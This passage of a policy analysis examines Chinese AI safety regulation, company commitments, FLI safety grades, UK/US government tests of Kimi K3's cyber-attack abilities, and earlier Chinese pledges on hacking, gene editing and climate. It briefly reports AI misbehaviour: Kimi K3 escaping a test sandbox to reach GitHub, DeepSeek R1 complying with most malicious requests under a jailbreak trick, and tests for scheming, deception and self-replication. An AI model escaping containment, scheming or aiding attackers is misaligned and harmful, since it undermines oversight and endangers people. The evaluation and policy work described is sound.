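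Chinese rules for generative AI have so far mostly depended on what a product does and whether the public can use it. A rule that singles out models by size or rank gives regulators a definition of "frontier model" they could reuse if they ever wanted to require safety tests.

### An AI law still in preparation

China has no general AI law. In April 2025 Xi asked officials to speed up legislation, and several parts of the government have since promised to do so. Justice minister He Rong said at the annual legislative session in spring 2026 that research on AI legislation would accelerate that year. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, said much the same at the UN in August, according to The Straits Times.

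Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main economic planning agency, made the most specific promise on 3 November. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that he promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law, and safety standards and ethical guidelines covering the whole life cycle of AI. If the life cycle includes training, the standards would apply to models before their release, unlike existing rules for public AI services.

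The Vietnamese report *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, published by Báo Mới, adds that Wang wants developers and operators to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. A legal duty to disclose them would help in the talks with Washington, since Beijing can't reliably report an incident that a Chinese company has kept from it. Wang also promised transition periods, regular reviews and regulatory sandboxes that leave room for mistakes, to reduce the burden on companies. Báo Mới describes the plan as a way to prevent loss of control, but that phrase isn't in Caixin's account of Wang's remarks and may be a journalist's interpretation.

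Chinese legal scholars have tried to fill the gap with unofficial drafts. A group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the third version of its model law in March 2025. According to AI Safety in China, the draft would require licences for high-risk uses and protect whistleblowers, including people who report that a company deliberately distorted safety assessment results. That protection would be especially valuable for loss-of-control risks, because employees may be the only people who see a worrying test result. Scholars at Zhejiang University published another proposal in October 2026.

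The legislature did not pass an AI law at its session in early November. It did ratify the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, less than four months after China signed it, as reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The state has moved faster to host an AI governance organisation than to set duties for its own companies, although the comparison is a little unfair because ratifying a short agreement is much easier than writing a law for a whole industry.

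### The institute that China built

CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, could in principle do the monitoring that Xi asked for. The best account of it is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

Most of the people who built China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes had already warned about catastrophic risks. Singer and colleagues single out Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Yi Zeng, who had all signed joint statements. They wanted a Chinese institute after Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. Several Chinese panellists supported the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024, and some people read the Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight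 the next month as support for it. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and some claimed on their websites to represent the national institute.

The government avoided choosing between institutions by setting up CnAISDA as a network. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. Singer and colleagues were surprised by the last of these, which belongs to the industry ministry, works mainly on industrial development and has little connection to AI safety. They suggest it may provide support services, or represent economic development among people worried about safety. Tsinghua is at the centre of the network, whose listed address and telephone number are at the university.

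Sources date CnAISDA's founding to either 2024 or 2025. In June 2024 Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network", a separate initiative. In September 2024 he showed a slide at the UN that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is almost word for word CnAISDA's Chinese name, so the plan and the name existed by then. But months passed without an official announcement, and CnAISDA first appeared in public in February 2025, at an event during the AI summit in Paris. February 2025 is therefore the better founding date, though planning began in 2024 or earlier.

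In mid-2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. China's government is willing to spend on AI in general. Caixin reported in October 2026 that a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan had backed a first group of projects. CnAISDA had no power to test a company's model or delay a release. Some of its members test models, including for dangerous chemical knowledge, but Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work sometimes unclear.

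Fu Ying wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support", but no ministry had publicly taken responsibility for it. Singer and colleagues thought the National Development and Reform Commission might be backing it. If so, the agency promoting the AI law would also have a link to the scientists who want stricter rules.

The main text that CnAISDA distributed in Paris contains six proposals for international cooperation. The English version, reprinted by Singer and colleagues, calls for the "early warning thresholds" that ChinaTalk's contributor compared with Xi's formula. The Chinese version does not mention thresholds and calls only for early warning (预警) about systems that could bring catastrophic or existential risks. This weakens the suggestion that Xi's formula came from this text, because Chinese officials would have read the version without the distinctive idea of a measured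 threshold.

In the same text, the organisation says it wants the world to be able to contain the distribution and operation of dangerous models. This would be hard once a model's weights are public. But in the article that announced CnAISDA, Fu defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio's warnings, arguing that their openness makes problems easier to find. CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order.

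CnAISDA gives worried scientists a title and officials a reason to consult them. But it seems to have been built for talking to foreigners, since its website was only in English when Singer and colleagues wrote. It lacked the money, staff and authority to do the monitoring Xi had called for.

### How much faster the content rules came

Chinese regulators can move quickly when they want to. In July 2023, about eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, China issued final rules for generative AI services that required companies to uphold "core socialist values" and assess their systems before launch. Samm Sacks (2026) writes in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, an Arabic-language article, that providers must also register their algorithms for review before release. She says the review mainly checks that models comply with censorship. TC260 first described AI escaping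 human control in September 2024, but more than two years later no developer has a binding duty to test for it.

Part of the difference is that regulators had already issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on deepfakes in 2022, and could extend that system to chatbots. An inspector can also ask a chatbot about a banned subject and read the answer, whereas researchers have no reliable test for whether a model will one day resist its operators. Even so, the chatbot rules were milder than their first draft. Singer and colleagues note that the final version gave equal weight to development and safety, at a time when the government wanted economic growth after its pandemic lockdowns.

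The speed of the content rules also reflects priorities, and Sacks agrees that Party control is central to Chinese AI regulation. But her examples show that binding rules cover other harms too. New rules on companion chatbots, which can lead users to harm themselves, worried many of the companies she visited in the summer of 2026, and some withdrew their agents from app stores. In September the Supreme People's Court held that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property, in cases ranging from driverless cars to unfair pricing.

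Sacks thinks Chinese rules often follow incidents at home, because the Party needs to show that it responds to public complaints. For example, taxi drivers' protests over Baidu's driverless taxis in Wuhan drew the leadership's attention. This pattern may explain the gap between official words and rules better than indifference does, since no AI accident in China has yet frightened the public. But waiting for incidents is a poor way to handle catastrophic risk, because the first serious one could be too large to learn from. Liability after the fact has a similar weakness, since no company could pay for a catastrophe.

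### Whether anyone must test for dangerous abilities

No Chinese rule in force seems to require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading human control, before training or releasing it. The assessments under the 2023 rules mainly cover content, and TC260's advice on broader testing is not binding. In 2025, AI Safety in China found that, apart from TC260's framework, Chinese regulations and standards barely covered AI's contribution to biological risks.

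The state has begun to build its own common benchmark for large models, which addresses data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). A model could avoid both defects and still help an attacker.

Sacks also describes a report on advanced AI risks, published in September 2026 and linked to the CAC, that covers attacks on power and transport systems as well as catastrophic loss of control of superintelligence. It recommends assessments before deployment, monitoring and verification. The report is further evidence that people around the regulator understand foreign researchers' concerns, but like TC260's framework, it only makes recommendations.

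Without such a requirement, regulators have nothing to enforce, and no Chinese regulator is known to have delayed or withdrawn a model because of what it could do. Kimi K3 was an obvious candidate for such action. A British government institute, not a Chinese one, found that the model could get around a test environment, and no Chinese regulator seems to have announced an investigation since.

Without waiting for the AI law, the CAC could add tests for weapons knowledge, cyberattacks and evading shutdown to the content assessment that companies already have to pass before they launch a chatbot. The tests would still miss models that a company trains and uses only internally, but they would be the first binding requirement to put the phrase "early warning" into practice.

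## What Chinese AI companies do about extreme risks

No Chinese rule in force seems to require companies to test their models for weapons knowledge or loss of control, so companies largely decide for themselves how to handle these risks. Several have promised to manage them. But none of the three Chinese developers graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had published a frontier safety policy (which the index calls a safety framework), while five of the six Western companies had.

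### What the companies promised

Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, made the most demanding promise. In May 2024 it was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined days before the Paris summit.

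Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. In a Future of Life Institute survey sent out in April 2026, more than a year after the deadline, Z.ai answered that it had not yet published one. The French company Mistral, which also signed in Seoul, has no framework either. But Z.ai's leaders had also personally endorsed stronger demands, as Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red lines and Tang Jie signed the Venice statement.

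Organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and their absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest, according to the Carnegie Endowment commentary. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, signed a Chinese set of promises instead. The AI Industry Alliance, which belongs to the state think-tank CAICT, drew them up. According to AGORA's summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research.

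The Carnegie Endowment and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found these promises very similar to the Seoul ones, whereas Alex Colville suspected that "safety" in them meant censorship. The clauses the Future of Life Institute quotes don't fully support either reading. One asks companies to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which is close to the concern about catastrophe. The clause on testing covers general understanding and reasoning, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, so it is mostly a promise to make reliable products. None of the quoted clauses commits a company to stop developing a model it can't make safe.

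The Chinese promises are also harder to check. An outsider can find out whether a company has a safety team. Another clause requires companies to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but they need not disclose the baselines, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has defined any. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed such commitments as "generic".

The closest Chinese equivalent to the frameworks of American companies came from a state-backed laboratory. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that combines red lines with "yellow lines", which are early warnings like the thresholds in the Venice statement. The laboratory also tested Chinese and foreign models for, among other things, skill at cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. It reported that none had crossed a red line, but it couldn't rule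 out that most had reached the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

Because the laboratory described its tests, other researchers can repeat them or dispute the thresholds. The laboratory had some stake in the result, since it trains its own models. The larger limitation is that its framework doesn't bind Alibaba, DeepSeek or anyone else who releases models to the public.

### What they disclose

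The Future of Life Institute collected evidence from public documents and its survey up to 3 June 2026. Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

| Company and model | Published safety framework | Published results of dangerous-capability tests | Outside testing before release | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | None | None, by its own account | More than ten technical staff, working on product safety |
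| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | None | None | No public mention | Safety teams for the model and for the company; size unknown |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None | None | No public mention | Not known |

Z.ai has tested a model for a dangerous ability without presenting the result as part of a risk assessment. Its technical report for GLM-5 gives a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark of whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4.7's results on the same benchmark in the cyber risk section of its safety documentation, where it used them to help judge how much harm the model could do.

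Z.ai's survey answers were better on emergencies. The company said it could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. It also said it had held a live emergency drill and had a duty roster and a line of contact with government agencies. It reported a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests showed that a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, but it has published no such threshold, so outsiders cannot tell what would trigger a notification. Z.ai said it had an internal plan for controlling human-level AI but had not published it because the field was changing quickly and many solutions were uncertain.

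These are Z.ai's own statements, and the institute could not verify them. The company's safety team also works on immediate problems, such as stopping users from getting round a chatbot's refusals. Z.ai did not list any group that studies whether future models might resist control.

OpenAI, by contrast, had two governments and several private groups test GPT-5.5 or its early versions, including for skill at cyberattacks and for scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goal. But OpenAI offers to pay its testers, though some decline, and the testers finished only after OpenAI's staff had begun using the model widely. The Future of Life Institute also found that none of the nine companies had commissioned an independent review of its safety tests or run a trial of how much its current flagship model helps people do harm.

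### Chinese and Western grades

For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the results as American letter grades, from A (best) to F (fail).

| Company | Overall (previous edition) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
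| Anthropic (US) | C+ (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C (C+) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | C (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta (US) | D+ (D) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | D- (D) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI (US) | F (D) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | F (D) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
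| Mistral (France) | F (not graded) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, where grades depend on what a company reports about its own tests. Z.ai and Alibaba did much better on current harms, which includes other organisations' measurements of how models behave. They scored above Meta, xAI and Mistral and not far below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reviewers found Alibaba's results stronger than they had expected and credited it with being more open than its peers about its models' tendencies to misbehave. This pattern suggests that the overall grades partly measure how much a company publishes. The better results on current harms are weak evidence about catastrophic risk, however, because the benchmarks mainly cover ordinary safety, such as refusing harmful requests.

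The institute campaigns against the development of superintelligence, so it isn't a neutral examiner. Its ten indicators for information sharing include a company's support for the institute's 2025 call for a ban and the company's answers to the institute's survey. Three others concern voluntary schemes run by the G7, the European Union and the hosts of the Seoul summit, which Chinese companies have less reason to join. The panel also includes Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who have both signed warnings about human extinction, but their views would probably lower every company's grades, not only those of Chinese companies. To help reviewers be fair, the institute gave them a summary of Chinese law and standards.

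American companies earned higher marks partly for their frameworks, but they have since loosened the strictest promises in them. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain limits, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. So Chinese and American companies differ more in testing and disclosure than in readiness to stop. If a Chinese company published thresholds, American companies would also lose one argument they could use for loosening theirs.

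### What government testers measured

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 a few days after its launch on 16 July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with American models and with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the best model at cyberattacks that anyone could download.

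In one test, models had to turn each of 41 recent, known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into a working attack, and the testers scored their progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the target, whereas the strongest American models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

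In the other test, each model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest models completed it in six and seven.

An attacker can try again after failing, so a success rate of one in ten offers limited reassurance. If attempts were independent and the true rate were 10%, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success. With so few test attempts, the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and repeated failures on a real network might raise an alarm.

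The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. They can't compare these safeguards with those of American models, because they switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The public versions of the American models have safeguards on.

In an earlier evaluation that compared refusals, the same American centre reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. DeepSeek has released newer models since, so the figure is evidence only about its practice in 2025.

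The American centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the controls on chip exports to China, and the commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. These are good reasons to look closely at which tests the centre chose and how it summarised them. The Kimi K3 assessment is still fairly easy to trust, because British officials worked on it too, the browser test is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, and the main conclusion, that Kimi K3 was well behind, does not exaggerate the danger from China.

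Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment during a separate test run by Frontier Security, an American company, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. The environment used software from Britain's AI Security Institute, which is probably why Reuters and CNA linked the test to the institute.

### Publishing the weights

Moonshot had planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, four days after the two governments released their findings, and the weights are now public. Nobody can recall published weights or stop any future user from removing the safeguards, so the decision to publish is better evidence of a company's priorities than signing a safety commitment.

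Moonshot may have considered the risk and concluded that Kimi K3 added little to what attackers could already do, since four closed models had completed the same simulated attack. But the companies behind closed models can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, which weakens that argument. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about the model's escape, and it isn't among the companies in the index, so its reasoning remains unknown.

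Open models also help defenders. The Standard reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Chinese developers also make this argument, pointing out that security teams can inspect and adapt an open model. It is a good argument for publishing a model that is about as useful to defenders as to attackers, but a much weaker one if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because defenders can't repair a population the way they can repair software.

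Commercial and political incentives also favour publishing model weights. Free models win users abroad, Xi has praised open source, and the draft export rules exempt models whose weights are already public. A company that published for these reasons alone would behave like one that had assessed the dangers and found them small. An outsider could tell them apart only by seeing the company's pre-release tests or a case in which it held a model back.

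No Chinese developer is publicly known to have withheld a finished model because of what it could do. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted some of their most capable systems, sometimes under government orders. But Chinese companies may not yet have faced the same choice. On the browser test, the strongest American models succeeded in about half the cases at something Kimi K3 could not do at all.

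### Why the gap exists

Weaker models explain some of the difference. Eric Xu argued that Chinese developers could not yet feel the risks their American competitors described, and the Kimi K3 results support him on the size of the American lead. A lag can explain why a company hasn't restricted its models, but not why it publishes no tests, because testing is how a developer finds out whether its model has become dangerous. Meta and xAI, which the institute also describes as behind the leaders in safety work, have published such results. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also show that American models are no longer the only ones that can attack a network on their own.

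A shortage of money and staff may explain Z.ai's grade, since its safety team of about ten people can't do everything that OpenAI's several teams do. Mistral, the smallest Western company in the index, got the lowest score of all. But Alibaba, one of the richest technology companies in the world, got the same grade as Z.ai. Writing down thresholds takes little money or staff time, and Chinese companies could get help with the tests. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, counted more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations by the end of 2024, and at least three government-backed institutes had published tests for frontier risks. Concordia AI promotes AI safety in China and so has a reason to count generously, but the institutes' tests are public.

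State requirements seem to matter more. By the end of 2024, according to the same newsletter, 302 public AI systems had completed the state's registration, which mainly checks content. In 2023 companies delayed chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished its rules, then released many products once the rules took effect. Chinese developers can evidently hold a product back when the regulator expects it. The regulator has only advised companies on weapons knowledge and loss of control, and they have done little about these risks that outsiders can see.

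The index reviewers wrote that leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity". The institute's own description of the Chinese system is less critical, and suggests that companies make few voluntary commitments partly because they deal with the government through other channels. Both views can be right. A Chinese company may sensibly see little point in writing rules that the state might replace next year, but in the meantime nobody has set a limit.

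Weak disclosure remains the hardest explanation to rule out, because the institute says it often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. Z.ai's survey answers revealed an emergency drill and a notification policy, which suggests that the company took more care than its public documents showed. They also confirmed that Z.ai had commissioned no outside tests before release, so on that point the lack of evidence reflected a lack of outside testing.

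Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer, which is weaker evidence. They may test for biological weapons risks or deception and share the results only with officials, or keep them private for fear of advertising a dangerous ability or inviting new rules, so low disclosure does not prove that they take little care. But without disclosure, foreign governments and customers cannot rely on whatever care the companies do take. A company with good results could change this by publishing a short summary with each model.

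## How well earlier Chinese pledges predicted conduct

Outsiders see little of what Chinese companies and regulators do about extreme AI risks, but they can check how earlier Chinese promises turned out. Three useful comparisons are a 2015 commitment not to steal trade secrets by hacking, Chinese scientists' condemnation of the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and a 2020 pledge on carbon emissions. In all three, conduct matched the words most closely where powerful people in China had their own reasons to comply.

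### The promise not to hack for profit

On 25 September 2015, beside President Barack Obama in Washington, Xi said through an interpreter that the two governments would not "engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual properties". The White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) gives the full undertaking. It covers theft of trade secrets and other confidential business information, but only when the thief intends to give companies a competitive advantage, so it does not cover spying for national security.

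Beijing gave up little by making the promise and avoided a good deal of trouble. According to Segal and Laskai, in *A New Old Threat*, a brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, press reports that summer suggested Obama was ready to sanction Chinese state companies and senior officials over cyber theft. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first Washington summit, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate. Beijing would give up more by keeping the promise, because Chinese companies would lose a cheap source of foreign technology.

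The two governments also agreed to follow up with talks on cybercrime twice a year, starting before the end of 2015, and a hotline for disputes. China assigned its ministries of public security, state security and justice to the talks, along with the internet office now usually known as the CAC. These terms were more specific than the AI agreement of September 2026, which created an incident channel without defining an incident. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama still kept the option of sanctions and said the question was whether "words [are] followed by actions".

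Neither government could inspect the other's hackers, so the best public evidence came from security firms that investigate break-ins for their customers. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American firm FireEye, identified 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). In Reuters's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), security executives and government advisers said that Beijing appeared to be abiding by its pledge.

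But roughly two thirds of the fall came before the pledge, on the figures in The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*. It counts more than 60 active economic espionage operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, around two dozen when the leaders met and a handful afterwards. FireEye thought several things had contributed. Xi was centralising the army's cyber units and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends, security firms had exposed the hackers, and American prosecutors had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014. FireEye also noticed a further dip just before Xi's visit, which Beijing may have arranged to avoid embarrassment.

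Some of the hacking may have shifted to targets in other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites the Russian security firm Kaspersky, which reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

Within about two years of China's 2015 commitment, American officials were again accusing it of commercial hacking. In November 2017 prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese cybersecurity company, Boyusec, with breaking into Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the satellite-navigation company Trimble for commercial gain. In December 2018 they charged two more men, alleging that they worked with the Ministry of State Security and had reached victims in at least a dozen countries by hacking the firms that managed their data. Rosenstein said the alleged acts violated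 the 2015 commitment (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). Britain's foreign secretary said they also violated similar promises China had made to Britain and the G20 (The Jakarta Post, *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries*, 2018). In May 2024 the office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) found that China had "even become more aggressive" in acquiring foreign technology, particularly through cyber intrusions.

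These accusations come from governments in dispute with China, and the criminal charges are not convictions. In April 2018, before the second set of charges, CNAS (2018) argued that there was "fairly limited evidence" of intrusions that plainly broke the agreement's terms. Whether a theft broke the agreement depended on the thief's intent, which is hard to prove. For example, FireEye had seen hackers collect files on navigation technology, which could help either a missile programme or a manufacturer. Even so, later indictments and findings by several governments make it more likely than not that China broke the promise.

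Segal and Laskai suggest two explanations. Beijing may never have meant to stop. It may have already planned a lull while it moved the work from the army's noisy hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security, and used that lull to win diplomatic credit. Or it may have meant to stop but changed its mind when the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. If the tariffs changed its mind, even a sincere agreement on AI could collapse over a dispute about chips. If Beijing never meant to stop, assigning ministries and setting up hotlines is weak evidence of sincerity. The Ministry of State Security was one of the bodies Beijing assigned to the talks on cybercrime, which made it partly responsible for keeping the promise, and American prosecutors later linked it to violations.

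### The scientists who condemned He Jiankui

In November 2018, He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, said he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to protect them from HIV. Within a day or so, more than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a letter calling the experiment "crazy" and urging the authorities to act. Reuters' *Chinese court sentences 'gene-editing' scientist to three years in prison* (2019) described the backlash in China and abroad as "fast and widespread".

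The scientists lost almost nothing by signing and probably benefited, because He had put the reputation of all Chinese biologists at risk. The state also gave up little by taking this position, since no Chinese industry depended on editing babies.

The authorities began investigating immediately, according to *Man sentenced for illegal medical practice* (Zhang, 2019). Thirteen months later, a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. A third edited baby had been born by the time of the sentencing, according to *Three sentenced in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (Xinhua, 2019). The authorities also banned He for life from work in reproductive technology, according to *Chinese Scientist Who Edited Babies’ Genes Sentenced to Prison* (Bloomberg, 2019).

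The court convicted the three men of practising medicine illegally, because China had no specific crime of implanting an edited embryo. A health-ministry rule from 2003 prohibited genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction, but it carried no prison sentence of its own. In December 2020 the legislature amended the criminal law to punish anyone who implants a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in serious circumstances, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. In 2024 the science ministry issued ethical guidelines that also ruled out clinical use of embryo editing.

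China therefore took about two years to go from the embryo scandal to a criminal law. Regulators have now gone slightly longer than that without a binding rule on loss of control since TC260 first warned about it. The embryo law was easier to pass, though, because hardly anyone wanted to do what it banned, whereas many Chinese companies want to build more capable AI.

He Jiankui's case also shows that joint statements may not predict what every scientist will do. Most biologists already opposed what he did, and the 2003 rule was in place, but he and his collaborators forged ethics documents and went ahead. Outsiders learned about the babies only because He wanted recognition and journalists had started to investigate. The scientists' letter was a good guide to how the state would treat him afterwards, but if they had written it a year earlier, it would have been a poor guide to what the least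 careful laboratory in China would do.

### The climate pledge

On 22 September 2020 Xi told the UN General Assembly that China aimed for its carbon dioxide emissions to peak before 2030 and to reach carbon neutrality, removing as much as it emits, before 2060. This would cost far more than the other two commitments, because coal supplied most of China's electricity and employed millions of people. But the government also had strong reasons of its own to pursue these goals, because China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries and imports most of its oil.

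Outsiders can check much of China's progress on its climate pledges without Beijing's permission. They estimate emissions from fuel use, trade and industrial output, and use satellite images to see which power stations exist. They still depend partly on Chinese energy statistics, which the government has revised before. In 2021 the Party set up a leading group under a vice premier to supervise work on the pledges, and the National Development and Reform Commission coordinated the plans.

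Three months after the UN speech, Xi set a target of 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030, and China passed it in 2024. Independent estimates suggest that emissions stopped growing around early 2024 and stayed roughly level through 2025. That could be the peak, but nobody can be sure until more years have passed, and the deadline for peaking is still more than three years away.

China's record on coal is much worse. In April 2021 Xi told a climate summit that China would "strictly control" coal-power projects. After electricity shortages later that year, officials approved many new plants, and builders began work on about 95 gigawatts of coal capacity in 2024, the most in nearly a decade. The new plants need not raise emissions much if operators run them only when wind and solar output is low. But officials evidently put a secure electricity supply ahead of the plain meaning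 of Xi's pledge.

China fulfilled an older climate promise late. At the 2015 press conference, Obama praised China for announcing a national cap-and-trade system, in which companies buy and sell emissions permits. Trading did not begin until July 2021, and at first only power companies took part.

### What went with compliance

| | Reasons at home to comply | Who outside could check | Who was responsible in China | Result |
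|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Army reform, at first; later few | Security firms, by investigating break-ins | Several ministries, including state security | Fewer intrusions for about two years, then renewed accusations |
| Embryo editing, 2018 | Scientific reputation; no industry in favour | Almost nobody until He went public | Police, a court, then the legislature | Prison in 2019, criminal law in 2020 |
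| Climate, 2020 | Solar and battery industries, less imported oil | Foreign researchers, from energy data and satellites | A Party leading group and the planning agency | Clean-energy target met early; emissions roughly level; many new coal plants |

Domestic interest seems to matter most. It explains why conduct differed between the cases and also within the climate pledge, where officials built solar farms enthusiastically but also built coal plants when they feared blackouts. It also fits the hacking case, where intrusions fell while Xi was reining in the army's hackers for his own reasons.

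Outside verification helped less by itself. Security firms watched Chinese hackers throughout, and their evidence gave Washington grounds to threaten sanctions, but the intrusions resumed. Segal and Laskai report that experts warned in 2016 that the recorded fall in intrusions might partly reflect hackers becoming harder to trace. Verification probably works best when someone is willing to impose a penalty and the other side can't easily hide.

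Putting a ministry in charge of a pledge helps if the ministry wants the pledge to succeed. The planning agency could gain from clean energy, whereas the Ministry of State Security had little to gain from giving up espionage.

Pledges about loss of control of AI share some features with the earlier pledges that China kept. No Chinese leader wants a system that he cannot shut down, so Beijing has its own reasons to demand kill switches, monitoring and emergency plans. It has much weaker reasons to accept a pause or withhold a profitable model. Foreign testers can examine any open-weight model that a Chinese company publishes, as the British and American governments did with Kimi K3, but they cannot see experiments inside a laboratory. In that respect, AI research is more like He's work than like a power station. It is also unclear which ministry would be in charge. The CAC has written about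 models that escape, but the minister of state security left them off his list of AI risks.

### Why three cases cannot give a rate

These results don't give a reliable estimate of the share of its promises that China keeps. Even if someone had drawn three pledges at random and China had clearly kept two, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 9% to about 99%. These cases are also not a random sample. They are well known and their outcomes are at least partly visible, so they could not include a promise that officials broke in secret.

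Other promises from the same 2015 visit show that the Chinese government can look reliable or unreliable depending on which pledge is chosen. Both governments promised nearly complete bans on importing and exporting ivory and steps against the domestic trade, and China closed its legal ivory market at the end of 2017. At the same press conference, Xi said China "does not intend to pursue militarization" of the Nansha (Spratly) Islands in the South China Sea. By December 2016, satellite images showed anti-aircraft guns there.

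The three cases are more useful for suggesting what to look for than for predicting what Beijing will do. They also cannot show which conditions caused the outcomes, because some of the conditions occurred together. For example, the planning agency was both responsible for the climate pledge and well placed to benefit from it.

### How much a warning should change the estimate

A worked example with invented numbers can illustrate how differently words and acts that require sacrifice should count as evidence. The question is whether Chinese leaders would make real sacrifices to prevent loss of control over AI, which is a stricter test than whether they fear it.

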